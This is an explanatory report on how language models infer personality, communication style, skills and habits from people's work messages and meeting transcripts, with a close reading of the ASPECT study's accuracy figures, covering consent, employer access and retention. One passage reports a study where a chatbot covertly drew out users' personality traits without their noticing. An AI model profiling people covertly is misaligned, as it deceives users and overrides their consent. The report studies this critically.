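# Personal Profiles Inferred from Work Messages and Meetings: Accuracy, Consent, On-Device Processing and Organisational Retention

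## Work messages, meeting transcripts and inferred profiles

An inferred profile is a description of a person that an AI model derives from their records and that the person never stated. The model is usually a language model, which reads and writes ordinary text, like the one behind ChatGPT. From a few months of someone's work chats and meeting transcripts, it can describe their personality, how they talk to colleagues, what subjects they know and what hours they keep, though parts of the description may be wrong.

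The idea of inferring personal profiles from digital records is older than language models. *Mimetic Alignment with ASPECT* (Shang, Cutrell and Marshall, 2026) cites earlier research that predicted personality from social media activity about as well as close acquaintances could. Language models make this much easier because they can work from raw conversation and need no separate training for each person. People may profile themselves because they want an assistant that drafts replies in their own manner, or because they are curious how they come across. But an employer, a software company or a colleague can use the same records to profile them.

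### What a work archive holds

Most office conversation by email and on chat systems such as Microsoft Teams and Slack leaves a record. Microsoft publishes a guide to eDiscovery in Teams, which is the search and collection of an organisation's records for a legal case or an investigation. The searchable material includes direct messages between two people, group chats, channel posts, reactions, meeting recordings and transcripts. It also includes metadata, which describes a conversation without containing its words, such as when a meeting began and ended, who joined and when each person left. Microsoft 365 stores a copy of each direct message in every participant's mailbox, where the ordinary mail program does not show it.

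Microsoft calculated that the average worker receives 117 emails a day and 153 Teams messages per weekday, based on usage data ending in February 2025 that excluded the EU and education. At that rate, a worker receives nearly 10,000 Teams messages in ninety days. Because these are messages received, anyone who exports their work chats also exports a great deal of what colleagues and clients wrote.

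In meetings, an AI notetaker records the conversation, transcribes it and writes a summary with a list of tasks. According to ABC News' *AI notetakers promise easy meeting recaps, but some professionals question their use* (2026), professionals worry most about not knowing where the data goes and how long it stays there. Some participants also bring their own notetaking device, and the others may not know that a transcript exists. The summary deserves some caution as source material because it is a model's account of what people said, and a profile built on it inherits any mistakes that model made.

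### Disclosure and inference

In an invented thread, Priya, an analyst, writes to her colleague Tom on a Monday evening that she has checked the client figures three times and wants to check them again before anyone sees them. Tom asks whether she can present them on Thursday at ten. Priya answers that she isn't free on Thursday mornings until March. Tom says that's fine and hopes this week's is easier on her than the last one. Priya then asks whether he still has the list of projects she led last year, with the revenue numbers, and says she'd like it by Friday if possible.

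Priya has disclosed that she checked some figures, that she is busy on Thursday mornings and that she wants a list. From this a model could infer that she is highly conscientious, that she is having medical treatment and that she is looking for another job, none of which she said. Each inference also has an ordinary alternative explanation. The client may have caught an error last time, Thursdays may be for an exhausting training course, and the list may be for her annual review. The best evidence for the health problem came from Tom, so a model could have inferred it even if Priya had been careful about what she said.

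Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues (2026), in *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?*, describe the process as two steps. A system extracts the facts a person stated, and then derives from those facts conclusions that the person did not state. Their example is a short email asking a manager for sick leave, from which a model can plausibly infer the writer's role, their relationship with the manager and something about their health. The text itself carries little of this information. The model supplies the rest from general knowledge of how workplaces operate and how people write to their bosses. That is why deleting sensitive words offers limited protection: Priya's thread contains no medical term to delete. (Engineers also use "inference" for the mere running of a trained model. Here an inference is a conclusion about a person.)

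In *Tell me something new*, the legal scholars Custers and Vrabec (2024) describe a practical difference between data that an organisation collects from people and data that it infers about them. People generally know the collected data already, such as their address or date of birth, but inferred data can be new to them. The reliability of inferred data also varies widely. An age calculated from a date of birth is reliable, but a prediction about someone's health may not be. Custers and Vrabec also describe how a generalisation becomes personal data. The statement that 55% of teenagers are gamers isn't about any particular person, but it becomes personal data about John when someone applies it to him because he is a teenager.

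In practice, the line between messages and inferred profiles blurs as soon as a system saves what it has read. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (Zaman and Hoque, 2026) audited 179,057 ChatGPT conversations from 1,057 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, along with ChatGPT's memory, the notes about a user that it carries from one conversation to the next. ChatGPT had created over 95% of these notes without an explicit request from the user, and it tended to condense temporary symptoms into permanent diagnostic traits. These were conversations with a chatbot rather than with colleagues, so the percentages are weak evidence about work chats, but the same mechanism would apply to any profile made of short saved statements. For example, "Thursday mornings are out until March" could be saved as "has a health condition", with no end date.

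### Four kinds of profile

A personality profile describes lasting dispositions, usually the Big Five traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and emotional stability (some questionnaires score its opposite, neuroticism). The guess that Priya is conscientious is part of this kind of profile. In *Can LLMs Infer Personality from Real-World Conversations?*, Zhu, Jin and Coifman (2025) had three language models estimate these traits from 555 interviews about recent emotional and social experiences. They compared the estimates with the speakers' answers to a short questionnaire completed in the same session.

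Communication style is narrower and covers how a person talks and writes to others. The Communication Styles Inventory (CSI), a validated questionnaire, rates it on six dimensions: expressiveness, preciseness, verbal aggressiveness, questioningness, emotionality and impression manipulativeness. Its statements, such as "I like to talk a lot," concern behaviour that other people could observe. Shang and colleagues, whose ASPECT system fills in this questionnaire from workplace data, chose it because Big Five traits relate only indirectly to conversation. For example, an introvert can run a lively meeting if the job requires it.

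An expertise profile lists what a person knows or can do. Microsoft sells one called People Skills, which uses activity from the past 90 days in documents, emails, chats and meetings, and typically refreshes its list every 30 days. Someone who writes a document about front-end development may get the tag "React" or "Angular", two programming tools, depending on which is the closest match in the skills list. Microsoft warns that results may be weaker for soft skills, since activity about a skill may not show that the person applies it. For example, someone who books rooms for negotiation training may send many messages about negotiation without doing any negotiating.

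The fourth kind, a behaviour-pattern profile, can be built from timestamps and contact lists, with hardly any message text. Viva Insights, another Microsoft product, shows users how much time they spend in meetings and email, whom they work with most and whom they are losing touch with. Microsoft's *Privacy guide for Personal Insights* describes the method as basic calculations on data the user could already see, and states that the product is not for profiling or monitoring and that only the user can view the results. Much of this is counting, such as recording that Priya sent forty messages after eight in the evening. It would be an inference to conclude from that count that she is overworked, disorganised or in a different time zone from her team.

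Priya's supposed illness and job search are circumstances that fit none of these four headings, and a model can infer them incidentally while building any kind of profile. Monteiro and colleagues use a finer scheme of identity, psychometric traits, interests, behavioural patterns, relationships and goals, in which at least the job search would fit. The four kinds are enough for most practical purposes, as long as readers remember that a model asked for a harmless list of skills processes the same messages as one asked for a list of secrets.

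### Who can see what

The user can see everything said in the conversations they take part in, and so can each colleague in those conversations. Tom has the same thread as Priya and could paste it into his own model.

How much an employer sees of its staff's messages depends on whether someone looks for them. The University of Nevada, Las Vegas's *Slack Messages and Privacy* gives staff a fairly typical description. In normal use only the participants see a direct message, but the university runs the system and may open content for legal, security, compliance or public-records purposes. How easily an employer can do this depends on its Slack plan. On the two cheapest plans, an owner or administrator can export public channels, but to export private channels and direct messages an owner must apply and show legal process, the members' consent or a right under the law. On the more expensive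 plans, an owner can apply for a self-service tool that also exports private conversations, and at the enterprise level the tool can export every conversation that a named person is part of. Slack makes the customer responsible for having suitable policies and complying with the law. Administrators can also monitor some activity without exporting messages. TechTarget's *Can Microsoft Teams chat be monitored?* explains that their Microsoft 365 dashboards show figures such as how many private chat messages a user has started.

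The software vendor's servers also hold or process the messages. Microsoft says that its workplace assistant, Copilot, follows the employer's permissions and retention policies, and that it does not use prompts or the work data they draw on to train foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which such products are built. According to ABC News, some technology companies do resell data from their notetaking tools or train models on confidential transcripts.

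The model provider, the company that runs the language model, may be a different firm from the vendor. Microsoft has made Anthropic a subprocessor for Copilot, which means that Anthropic handles customers' data on Microsoft's behalf and under its contract. Microsoft switches Anthropic's models on by default for most commercial customers outside the EU, the UK and the EFTA countries (Norway, Switzerland, Iceland and Liechtenstein). Directions on Microsoft (2026) reports that OpenAI's own servers have also been able to handle some Copilot requests since June 2026. When a person sends text straight to a provider, that provider's terms apply. OpenAI, for example, does not train on what developers send through its programming interface unless they opt in. By default, though, it keeps logs to detect abuse, which may contain prompts and responses, for up to 30 days, or longer where the law requires.

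People seem to care at least as much about who receives the inferences as about the inferences themselves. When Monteiro and colleagues showed 18 regular ChatGPT users 215 inferences from their own chat histories, they were more curious than distressed. They were generally comfortable with the chatbot's company using such inferences, but much less comfortable with advertisers and outside apps doing so. The study did not ask them about employers.

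### How to read an accuracy figure

Researchers usually test a profile by comparing it with a questionnaire the person filled in. They report several measures, which can give very different results. Suppose Priya rates herself on five statements, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), and two models also rate her.

| Statement | Priya | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Talks a lot | 1 | 3 | 2 |
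| Takes the lead in conversations | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Thinks before speaking | 3 | 5 | 2 |
| Makes people laugh | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Gets to the point quickly | 2 | 4 | 2 |

Mean absolute error is the average size of the gaps between two sets of ratings, ignoring their direction. Model A is off by 2 every time, so its error is 2. Model B's gaps are 1, 0, 1, 1 and 0, so its error is 0.6. Model B also matches Priya's ratings exactly on two of the five statements, while Model A matches none.

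Correlation measures whether two sets of numbers rise and fall together. It runs from −1 (one rises as the other falls) through 0 (no consistent relation) to 1 (they rise and fall in perfect step). Model A's ratings have a correlation of 1 because they correctly show where Priya is relatively high or low, even though they are too high. Model B's correlation cannot be calculated because all five of its ratings are 2, which it could have produced without using any messages.

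A rank correlation does the same using only the order of the ratings. Researchers can compute either kind of correlation across one person's answers, which tests whether the model predicts that person's pattern of higher and lower answers, or across many people on a single trait, which tests whether it can tell them apart. An employer comparing staff would need a good result on the second test, which a good result on the first does not guarantee.

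Model B shows why every accuracy figure needs a chance baseline, the score that guessing would earn. With five options, guessing is right 20% of the time. Shang and colleagues found exact matches in 23.8% of ratings, only slightly better than chance, but the same ratings had an average rank correlation of 0.39 with people's own, so they were more informative than the match rate suggests. Some studies report kappa, the share of the possible improvement over chance that the model achieved. If guessing gets 50% right and the model gets 60%, the model has gained 10 of a possible 50 points, and kappa is 0.2. A weighted kappa gives partial credit for near misses.

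Microsoft says early adopters of People Skills report "around 80%+ accuracy" when they check their inferred skills. That figure is hard to interpret on its own. A system that credited every office worker with "communication" and "spreadsheets" would also win a lot of approval, and checking the listed skills does not count the ones the system missed. People also misjudge their own skills, so their answers are an imperfect measure of accuracy.

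### Retention, export and processing on the device

Organisational retention means that the employer keeps messages, transcripts and AI records under its own rules, regardless of what the individual deletes. In Slack, those rules can range from keeping everything, including edits and deletions, to erasing messages after a set time. An export is a copy taken out of the system, and it is user-controlled when the individual obtains it and can then store, process or delete it as they choose. On-device processing means that the model runs on the user's own machine, so no text has to go to a model hosted on someone else's server.

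Andy Goldstein notes in *TechSonar reports* (2024) that an on-device system can still build a profile of its user, and that the profile can then be sent elsewhere, even to data brokers. Goldstein works for the European Data Protection Supervisor, which published the reports and oversees privacy in the EU's institutions.

Suppose Priya avoids that too. She exports her chats, runs a model offline on her laptop, reads the resulting profile, and deletes both the profile and the export. Her employer and Tom still have the thread about Thursday mornings. What does she gain by processing her messages privately if her employer keeps them anyway?

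## How a language model builds a profile from work conversations

How much Priya has to protect depends on what a model can learn from her messages and how much of that is right. ASPECT, the system that fills in the Communication Styles Inventory from workplace data, is a good example because Shang and colleagues, at the University of Washington and Microsoft Research, published its steps, scores and mistakes in detail in March 2026. They designed it for AI agents that write messages or attend meetings on someone's behalf. Each participant in their study exported the previous 90 days of meeting transcripts, group chats and direct messages, and ran the profiling software on their own laptop.

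### The questionnaire behind the profile

The CSI gives the model a fixed list of things to look for. It has 92 statements, grouped into 23 facets of four statements each, and the facets are grouped into the six dimensions. Expressiveness, for example, covers talkativeness, conversational dominance, humour and informality. People rate their agreement with each statement from 1 to 5. Some statements are reverse-scored, so a 5 for "I have a hard time being humorous in a group" counts as a 1 towards the humour score. A facet score is the average of its four statements, and a dimension score is the average of its facets.

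Shang and colleagues report that every dimension of the CSI had a reliability above 0.80 in the original validation with 815 people, which means that answers to the statements within a dimension tended to go together. That supports its use as a self-report questionnaire. Completing it from messages is harder for a model, because some statements concern things that a chat log can't contain, such as "I sometimes put on a very seductive voice when I want something."

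### From messages to scores

The pipeline first divides the export into batches small enough for the model to read at once, then searches them for one facet at a time. For humour, for example, the model receives a batch, a definition of the facet and its four statements. Its instructions are to act as an objective observer and find two to five concrete instances of the behaviour. It records each instance as an excerpt of two to five conversational turns, with a summary of the situation and the social dynamics.

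After the scan, the model scores the 92 statements one by one. It receives each statement with the evidence for its facet, and returns a rating from 1 to 5 and a brief rationale. The four statements in a facet share the same evidence. The model was o1, a reasoning model that OpenAI released in 2024, so a current model might avoid some of the misreadings that participants found.

An export that filled ten batches would need 230 requests for the scan and another 92 for the scores, whereas a single request can produce a rough profile. *Speak for Me* (2026), which describes an AI delegate for meetings, uses an approach similar to this single request. One prompt instructs the model to list what the user said and did, and then to fill in the user's role, goals, knowledge, formality, tone and favourite phrases together.

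Shang and colleagues scan the whole archive by facet so that the model looks for one pattern at a time and doesn't form a general impression of the person in a single pass. This seems sensible, since a general impression could easily influence every score, but they did not test it against a single pass. The nearest comparison is only mildly encouraging. In *Large Language Models as Digital Twins*, Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues (2026) gave four models the posts of particular Facebook users and had them answer a 60-item Big Five questionnaire as those users, either all in one prompt or one item at a time. Asking one item at a time did not make the models use the posts better, and adding a person's text produced the clearest gains with the single prompt. The paper also describes two earlier systems, PQ-Net and PsyCoT, that used questionnaire items to guide a model's reading, as ASPECT does.

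The other main design choice was to put everything in prompts and leave the model unchanged. An alternative is fine-tuning, or training the model further on one person's messages until it picks up their style. Fine-tuning needs a lot of data and computing for each person, and it changes numbers inside the model that the person can't read or correct. Training on people's preferences has a further problem, because what someone likes to read may differ from how they write. For example, a manager who wants short answers from an assistant may send very long emails.

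Retrieval takes less computing power than fine-tuning. The system keeps the messages in a searchable store and fetches relevant ones when it writes. But the search tends to find messages on the same subject. If Priya's agent had to decline a meeting, it would find her old messages about meetings, even if the best evidence of how bluntly she refuses things was in an argument about invoices. Shang and colleagues expected retrieval to make the agent's manner differ in each conversation. A written profile stays the same across conversations, and Priya can check every score in it against the excerpts. These were reasons for choosing the design, and the study did not test them against a fine-tuned or retrieval-based system.

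### One statement worked through

The statement "I often take the lead in a conversation" belongs to the conversational dominance facet. Suppose for simplicity that Priya's whole export fits into one batch and the scan finds three instances. On a Monday status call, she reads out the agenda and asks Tom to start with the client figures. On the next Monday's call, she cuts short a discussion of office chairs and moves everyone on to the launch date. In a group chat, she asks who will present on Thursday, and when nobody answers, she gives the job to Tom.

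The model stores the three excerpts with a note on each situation. It then scores the statement, giving Priya a 4 with the rationale that she repeatedly sets the agenda and redirects discussions, both in chat and in meetings. From the same excerpts, it gives her a 5 for often choosing the topics and a 4 for often deciding the direction. It gives her a 2 for the statement that other people usually determine what the discussion is about, which is reverse-scored and so counts as a 4. Her facet score is the average of 4, 5, 4 and 4, which is 4.25. If her scores for talkativeness, humour and informality were 3, 2 and 3.75, her expressiveness score would be the average of all four facets, 3.25.

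Priya rated herself 2 on taking the lead. The review screen marks gaps of two points or more in red, so she opens the excerpts and sees that two of the three come from a call she chaired while her manager was on leave. Tom leads most of their other conversations, but the scan was unlikely to collect those because its instructions are to find examples of the behaviour. Three examples show that Priya sometimes takes the lead, but the statement is about whether she often does, and the model can't judge that without also counting the times she didn't. One real participant raised this problem when reviewing conciseness, asking whether there were 75 short messages for every one or two long ones. Shang and colleagues suggest that future versions should also search for counter-evidence.

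### When the model finds nothing

ASPECT scores a facet even when the scan finds no evidence for it. It treats the lack of evidence as a sign that the person doesn't behave that way, so someone with no recorded outbursts gets a 1 for "I tend to snap at people when I get annoyed." This often works. One participant who received a 1 for anger had rated themselves 1.75 and said they had never been angry at work.

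A low default works less well for feelings that people keep to themselves. On defensiveness, which covers how much criticism affects someone, ASPECT's scores averaged 1.80 points below people's own. One participant said that comments did affect them but they didn't show it in writing. A low default also tends to flatter people, because the scan mostly found nothing for unattractive facets, such as anger.

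Other systems handle missing evidence differently. The rating prompt in *Personality, Role, and Expressive Style in Large Language Models* (2026), a study of AI agents in dialogue, tells the model to give a neutral 3 when the evidence is weak and to say so in its justification. Di Cursi and colleagues let their models answer "NA". A neutral score makes people look more average than they are, while "NA" leaves visible gaps in the profile. ASPECT's review screen also helps readers see where evidence is lacking, by showing how many examples the model found. ASPECT's default was not entirely consistent, though, as participants also saw middling scores with no evidence behind them.

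The agreement figures include some exact matches between ASPECT and its participants that came from default scores. The pipeline would have given the same scores to anyone whose archive lacked evidence for those facets.

### How closely the scores matched

The 20 participants all worked for one large organisation, mostly in technical jobs. Each rated the 92 statements about how they communicate at work, which gave Shang and colleagues 1,840 pairs of ratings to compare. As noted above, 23.8% of the pairs matched exactly, and the mean absolute error was 1.39 points.

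That is a large error on a five-point scale. If people used the five options equally, a program that answered 3 to everything would be off by only 1.2 points on average. Real answers are rarely so evenly spread, so this is only a rough comparison. Di Cursi and colleagues measured this kind of baseline directly. When GPT-4 answered one item at a time, its average error on openness was 0.50 with a person's posts and 0.58 without them.

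Weighted kappa gives its partial credit for near misses through penalties. A wider gap earns a larger penalty, and the formula compares the average penalty with the one that would result from pairing the same ratings at random:

weighted kappa = 1 − (average actual penalty ÷ average penalty from random pairing)

In the quadratic version, the penalty is the square of the gap, so gaps of one, two and four points have penalties of 1, 4 and 16. If both sides used all five options equally, random pairing would give an average penalty of 4. ASPECT's weighted kappa of 0.34 would then mean an average penalty of 2.64, about a third of the way from chance to perfect agreement. Shang and colleagues probably did use quadratic weights, because their intraclass correlation, another measure of agreement between two raters, was almost the same at 0.345. *Rating scales to inform balance exercise difficulty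 during rehabilitation* explains that the two measures coincide under quadratic weights.

A kappa of 0.34 is "fair" on the scale that *Fostering Responsible Innovation in Health* applies, where that label covers 0.21 to 0.40. In the rehabilitation study, which compared patients' ratings with their physiotherapists', agreement had to reach at least 0.41 to be considered potentially useful for guiding exercise. Drafting emails is a different task, but 0.34 is still low for any decision that depends on the actual number.

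ASPECT did better at finding each person's relative highs and lows. The average rank correlation within each person's 92 ratings was 0.39. It rose to 0.47 when Shang and colleagues averaged the ratings into facets, and to 0.72 when they averaged them into the six dimensions. Some of this rise is expected because averaging cancels out errors on single statements.

### Right about the person, wrong about the ranking

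The correlations across people, which are the ones that matter to an employer comparing staff, were much weaker.

| Dimension | Mean absolute error | Average gap (ASPECT minus self) | Correlation across people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expressiveness | 1.02 | +0.99 | 0.48 |
| Verbal aggressiveness | 0.59 | −0.40 | 0.39 |
| Questioningness | 0.74 | +0.23 | 0.26 |
| Emotionality | 0.74 | −0.05 | 0.20 |
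| Preciseness | 1.69 | +1.69 | 0.18 |
| Impression manipulativeness | 0.82 | −0.47 | −0.03 |

With only 20 people, a correlation has to reach about 0.45 before the usual statistical test can distinguish it from zero, and only expressiveness does. Among the facets, humour had the highest correlation, at 0.43, and thoughtfulness had the lowest, at −0.26, meaning that people who rated themselves as more thoughtful tended to get slightly lower scores from ASPECT.

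The average gap for emotionality is small because errors in opposite directions largely cancelled out, so they don't show in the dimension score. ASPECT over-rated sentimentality by 0.79 points and worrying by 0.81, and under-rated defensiveness by 1.80.

A system can describe each person fairly well and still be bad at comparing people with one another. The table shows how this can happen, using three invented colleagues. Each cell gives the person's own score, followed by the model's.

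| | Preciseness | Expressiveness | Verbal aggressiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 5 / 3 | 3 / 2 | 1 / 1 |
| Ben | 4 / 4 | 3 / 2 | 1 / 1 |
| Leah | 3 / 5 | 2 / 2 | 1 / 1 |

For all three colleagues, the model correctly ranks preciseness highest, then expressiveness, then aggressiveness, so the rank correlation within each person is 1. It could have got this order right without reading any messages, because most people at work are more precise than aggressive. But it ranks the colleagues on preciseness in reverse order, a correlation of −1.

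Psychologists have the same difficulty with human judges. *Is what is beautiful good and still more accurately understood?* points out that someone can form an accurate impression of a stranger just by assuming that the stranger is like most people. *How are personality trait and profile agreement related?* (Allik, Borkenau and colleagues, 2015) compared 4,115 people's ratings of their own personalities with ratings by someone who knew them well. The two profiles of each person correlated at 0.57 on average. When the researchers removed what was typical of everyone, by scoring each trait relative to the group's average, the figure fell to 0.41. They also showed mathematically that trait agreement and profile agreement are identical, on average, once both traits and people have the same mean and spread. A large gap between them therefore suggests that judge and subject share a typical profile,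 or that some people or traits have more spread-out scores than others.

ASPECT has such a gap. Its correlations within people average 0.72 across the six dimensions, but its six correlations across people average only about 0.25. A good deal of the 0.72 probably comes from what the participants had in common. Shang and colleagues put each participant's ratings on a common scale to check whether people's habits of using the scale had distorted the result. The correlations stayed the same to three decimal places, as they had to, because shifting or stretching one person's ratings doesn't change a correlation within that person. Subtracting the group's average rating of each statement, as Allik's team did with traits, would have been more informative.

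ASPECT has no adjusted figure, so it can only be compared loosely with human judges. Ibrahim, Brill and colleagues (2023), in *The impostor phenomenon in the eye of knowledgeable others*, asked people's mothers and friends to fill in a questionnaire about them. The mothers' profiles correlated with people's own at 0.47 and the friends' at 0.41, which is close to ASPECT's 0.39. Removing the typical profile lowered the correlations to 0.29 for mothers and 0.23 for friends, and would probably lower ASPECT's too. The pattern also appears when models imitate survey respondents. Zhang and Ma (2026), in *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, consistently found higher correlations within people than across them, and *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) reports an accuracy of 0.748 but an average correlation of only 0.197.

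A bad ranking matters a lot for hiring and promotion, but it may not matter much to someone who wants an assistant to write in their style, since that doesn't require comparing them with anyone else. *The incremental validity of communication styles over personality traits for leader outcomes* (2013) reports that expressive and precise communication helps to predict how leaders fare, beyond what extraversion and conscientiousness already predict. ASPECT over-rated expressiveness and preciseness more than any other dimensions. An employer who used it to pick team leaders would learn very little about which candidates were precise, because almost all of them would be rated that way.

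### What people changed when they saw the evidence

After the questionnaire, participants went through their profiles facet by facet while thinking aloud. The screen showed ASPECT's scores beside their own, with the excerpts and the rationale for each rating. Participants gave explicit feedback in 411 facet reviews, which Shang and colleagues sorted into five groups.

| Outcome | Reviews | Share |
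|---|---|---|
| The scores agreed and the participant accepted the evidence | 141 | 34% |
| The participant kept their own score and rejected ASPECT's | 142 | 35% |
| The participant chose a compromise | 42 | 10% |
| The participant adopted ASPECT's score | 31 | 8% |
| No clear decision | 55 | 13% |

Elsewhere the paper gives the share of compromises as 24%, or 99 of 411, which doesn't match these counts. The counts are more likely to be right, because they add up to 411 and the paper used the 42 compromises and 31 adoptions to get its figure of 17.7% for reviews in which people changed their own score. The researchers think that five to ten cases in each group might belong in a different one, but that is far too few to explain the difference.

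Some people who changed their minds had forgotten things. One participant didn't think they made others laugh until they saw examples. Another decided they talked more than they had thought. A third had given themselves 1 out of 5 for ingratiation, which they took to mean sycophancy, while ASPECT gave them a 4. After seeing examples of their routine compliments, they settled on a 2 or 3. The disagreement was partly about what the word meant, which a list of scores without excerpts would not have shown.

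People also objected to which version of themselves ASPECT described. One participant accepted that their messages were well structured but said this took effort and was not really who they were. The effortful version may be the right one for an agent to copy when writing work messages, but it would be a mistake to treat it as a fact about the person's character.

Shang and colleagues may be too generous when they argue that the changes make the original agreement figures a conservative lower bound. Participants saw excerpts that the pipeline had picked to support its own ratings, but never an equally well-argued case for a different score, so some may have been swayed by a persuasive explanation. They also rejected ASPECT's score in 142 (about two thirds) of the 215 cases where the scores differed and the participant made a clear choice.

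### How the mistakes arise

Many of the rejected scores reflected the participant's job rather than their personality. One participant scored high for talkativeness because they gave presentations. Another, a project manager, scored high for worrying because the job involves writing about risks. A third, who was scored as dominant, said any teammate in the same meetings would have looked the same. The excerpts in these cases were often accurate, but the scores relied on the assumption that people would behave the same way without the role, which 90 days of work messages could not test.

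The model made a different sort of error with tone. It classified a sarcastic remark about dirty green walls as sentimentality, and "Don't do it," a joke between close colleagues, as giving orders. It labelled one participant's sincere praise for some interns as an attempt to win them over. These errors occur at the first step, when the model selects the evidence, so careful scoring afterwards can't correct them.

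The model also credited some participants with things their colleagues had said. This happened to one person who had hosted a meeting, and Shang and colleagues list attribution to the host's microphone among the typical signs of the problem. If Tom complains in a meeting room where Priya's laptop is recording, her profile may describe his complaint as hers. The model occasionally invented sentences too, but the researchers considered these superficial and unlikely to affect the scores. Misattribution seems more serious, because the excerpt is a real quotation and looks convincing to anyone who wasn't at the meeting.

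Mistakes can spread because the four statements in a facet share their evidence. One participant complained that a single example of worry had pushed every statement about worry up to 5. In the other direction, the pipeline scores each facet without looking at the rest, so it can produce a profile that contradicts itself. It told one person that they were concise and also that they talked a lot. (Both can be true of someone who makes many short remarks, but the participant saw it as a contradiction.)

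ASPECT's largest and most consistent error was over-rating preciseness. The mean absolute error and the average signed gap were both 1.69, so ASPECT must have scored practically every participant above their own rating. Shang and colleagues offer two explanations for the system's biases. The one that fits this error much better is that people edit their work messages and write them for a purpose, so nearly everyone looks organised in them. Two participants who thought of themselves as unstructured realised that they habitually polished messages before sending them. The other explanation, the low default for missing evidence, would make preciseness scores too low.

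The facet scores support this explanation. ASPECT over-rated structuredness by 1.39 points and thoughtfulness by 1.27. The whole dimension was over-rated by 1.69, so the other two facets, conciseness and substantiveness, must have been about two points too high on average. Substantiveness means discussing important matters and avoiding small talk, and work records tend to miss small talk. One participant said their team chatted for five minutes before anyone started recording. Modesty may also explain part of the gap, since some people decided during the review that they had been too hard on themselves.

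A longer export would not necessarily make the profile more accurate. In *Can AI Guess What You Know?* (Watanabe and Ishimaru, 2026), models estimated people's skills from Slack messages, and their accuracy depended only weakly on how many messages each person had written. Another 90 days of recorded meetings would still leave out what people say before each recording starts.

### Replies written from the profile

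A profile with mistakes might still be good enough for drafting messages, so Shang and colleagues tested that separately. They wrote ten workplace situations, such as a last-minute schedule change or a dispute over who deserves credit, and filled in details from each participant's work. For each situation, the participant saw three unlabelled replies in random order. One was written with no information about the participant. Another used a style description drawn from the participant's questionnaire answers. The third used a description drawn from ASPECT's profile, along with snippets of evidence from the participant's messages.

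Participants ranked the ASPECT reply first in 85 of 200 cases (42.5%), the generic reply in 32.5% and the self-report reply in 25.0%. Random choices would have given each about 33%. Participants also rated how well each reply matched the way they would communicate. On a five-point scale, ASPECT replies averaged 3.33, generic replies 3.09 and self-report replies 2.95. ASPECT's lead over the self-report replies was statistically significant. Its lead over the generic replies was small, and was significant for ratings (p = 0.045) but not for rankings.

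The model had snippets of people's real conversations when it wrote the ASPECT replies but not when it wrote the self-report replies, so the comparison can't show whether ASPECT knew people's style better than they did themselves. A few lines of someone's real conversation may help a model imitate them far more than a score of 4 for informality, whoever supplied the score. The researchers regard the snippets as part of the profile because the pipeline can't produce ratings without them. That is reasonable for judging the product as a whole, but it leaves open whether the 92 ratings contributed anything. A fourth set of replies, based on people's own ratings plus the snippets, would have helped to answer that question. The ASPECT replies also used the profile from before people reviewed it, so the study can't show whether their corrections would have improved the replies.

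Preferences differed widely between people, which the averages don't show. When Shang and colleagues grouped participants by both their rankings and their ratings, ten preferred the ASPECT replies, four the generic ones and two the self-report ones, and four had no clear preference. Preferences also varied by situation. ASPECT's replies came first in five of the ten situations and generic ones in four, including the schedule change and planning a team celebration, where a bland message was probably enough.

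One of the four who preferred generic replies compared them to a plain Halloween mask, which fits nobody in particular and is fine to wear. They compared the personalised replies to a mask moulded badly to their own face, which they found deeply uncomfortable.

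## How accurate the inferences are

ASPECT's scores came from 20 people at one organisation. Other researchers have tested language models on hundreds of people at a time, but mostly with interviews, chatbot conversations or social media posts. The few studies that used something closer to office conversation had weak results.

### Drawing people out

In *Large Language Models Can Infer Personality from Free-Form User Interactions*, Peters, Cerf and Matz (2024) had 566 people in the US each send 15 messages to a chatbot built on GPT-4 and then fill in a 60-item Big Five questionnaire. GPT-4 scored each transcript three times. For each trait, the researchers correlated the average of the three scores with the questionnaire scores across people.

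The results depended mostly on the chatbot's instructions. The average correlation was 0.443 when the chatbot was told to draw out the five traits without the user noticing, 0.218 when it was told only to get to know the user, and 0.117 when it was a plain "helpful assistant" that responded to whatever people typed. Results did not differ significantly between participants told to chat naturally and those told to use the bot however they liked.

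People found the covert assessment about as natural and pleasant as the conversation in which the bot was only getting to know them. A workplace assistant that asks its own questions might therefore learn more about Priya than one that reads her old messages, and she might not notice. People don't write work messages to reveal their personality, and the same is true of requests in the plain assistant condition. But work messages show how someone treats colleagues, which requests to a chatbot rarely do, so it is hard to say which of the three figures is the best guide to how accurate inferences from work archives would be.

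Asking more questions seems to improve accuracy. In *Can LLMs Assess Personality?*, Matšenas, Lello and colleagues (2026) took 33 people through 20 short guided chats and found that the inferred personality scores had correlations between 0.38 and 0.58 with scores from a 50-item questionnaire. One question asked whether, after a long and exhausting day, the person would rather spend time alone or call a friend. This is a good question for measuring extraversion, but people rarely discuss such preferences in work threads about topics like client figures.

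### What a correlation means for one person

A correlation of 0.2 or 0.4 is easier to picture for a single person as how often the model would put someone in the correct half of the group. For example, the model is correct if it rates Priya as more extraverted than the typical participant and her own questionnaire agrees.

Assume that both sets of scores follow a bell curve and that the model's score is a mixture of the person's real score and random noise (statisticians call this a bivariate normal model). With every score measured from the average, in units of the usual spread, the mixture for a correlation of r is:

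model's score = r × real score + √(1 − r²) × noise

Now plot each person as a point, with their real score on one axis and the noise on the other. The points form a round cloud, equally dense in every direction. One straight line through the centre separates people whose real score is above average from those below, and another does the same for the model's score. The two lines cross at an angle of arccos(r). The model is wrong about the people in the two wedges between the lines, which contain a share arccos(r)/π of everyone. The rest are in the correct half:

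chance of the correct half = 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π

The table gives the result for several correlations. The last column, calculated with the same model, shows how many of the employees whom the model scores in the top tenth of staff on a trait really belong there.

| Correlation | In the correct half | Really in the top tenth, among those the model puts there |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (guessing) | 50% | 10% |
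| 0.1 | 53% | 13% |
| 0.2 | 56% | 17% |
| 0.4 | 63% | 27% |
| 0.7 | 75% | 47% |

The middle column is also the chance that the model puts two randomly chosen people in the right order. At 0.2, an employer comparing two random employees would rank them in the wrong order 44% of the time. Even at 0.4, about the best result Peters and colleagues obtained by getting people to talk about themselves, the model would put more than a third of people in the wrong half.

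These percentages are calculated as if the questionnaire answers were correct, but people sometimes misjudge themselves. The percentages also depend on the group being studied. Correlations tend to shrink when the people being compared are alike, and a team of accountants probably varies less in conscientiousness than the general public.

### Chat histories, diaries and interviews

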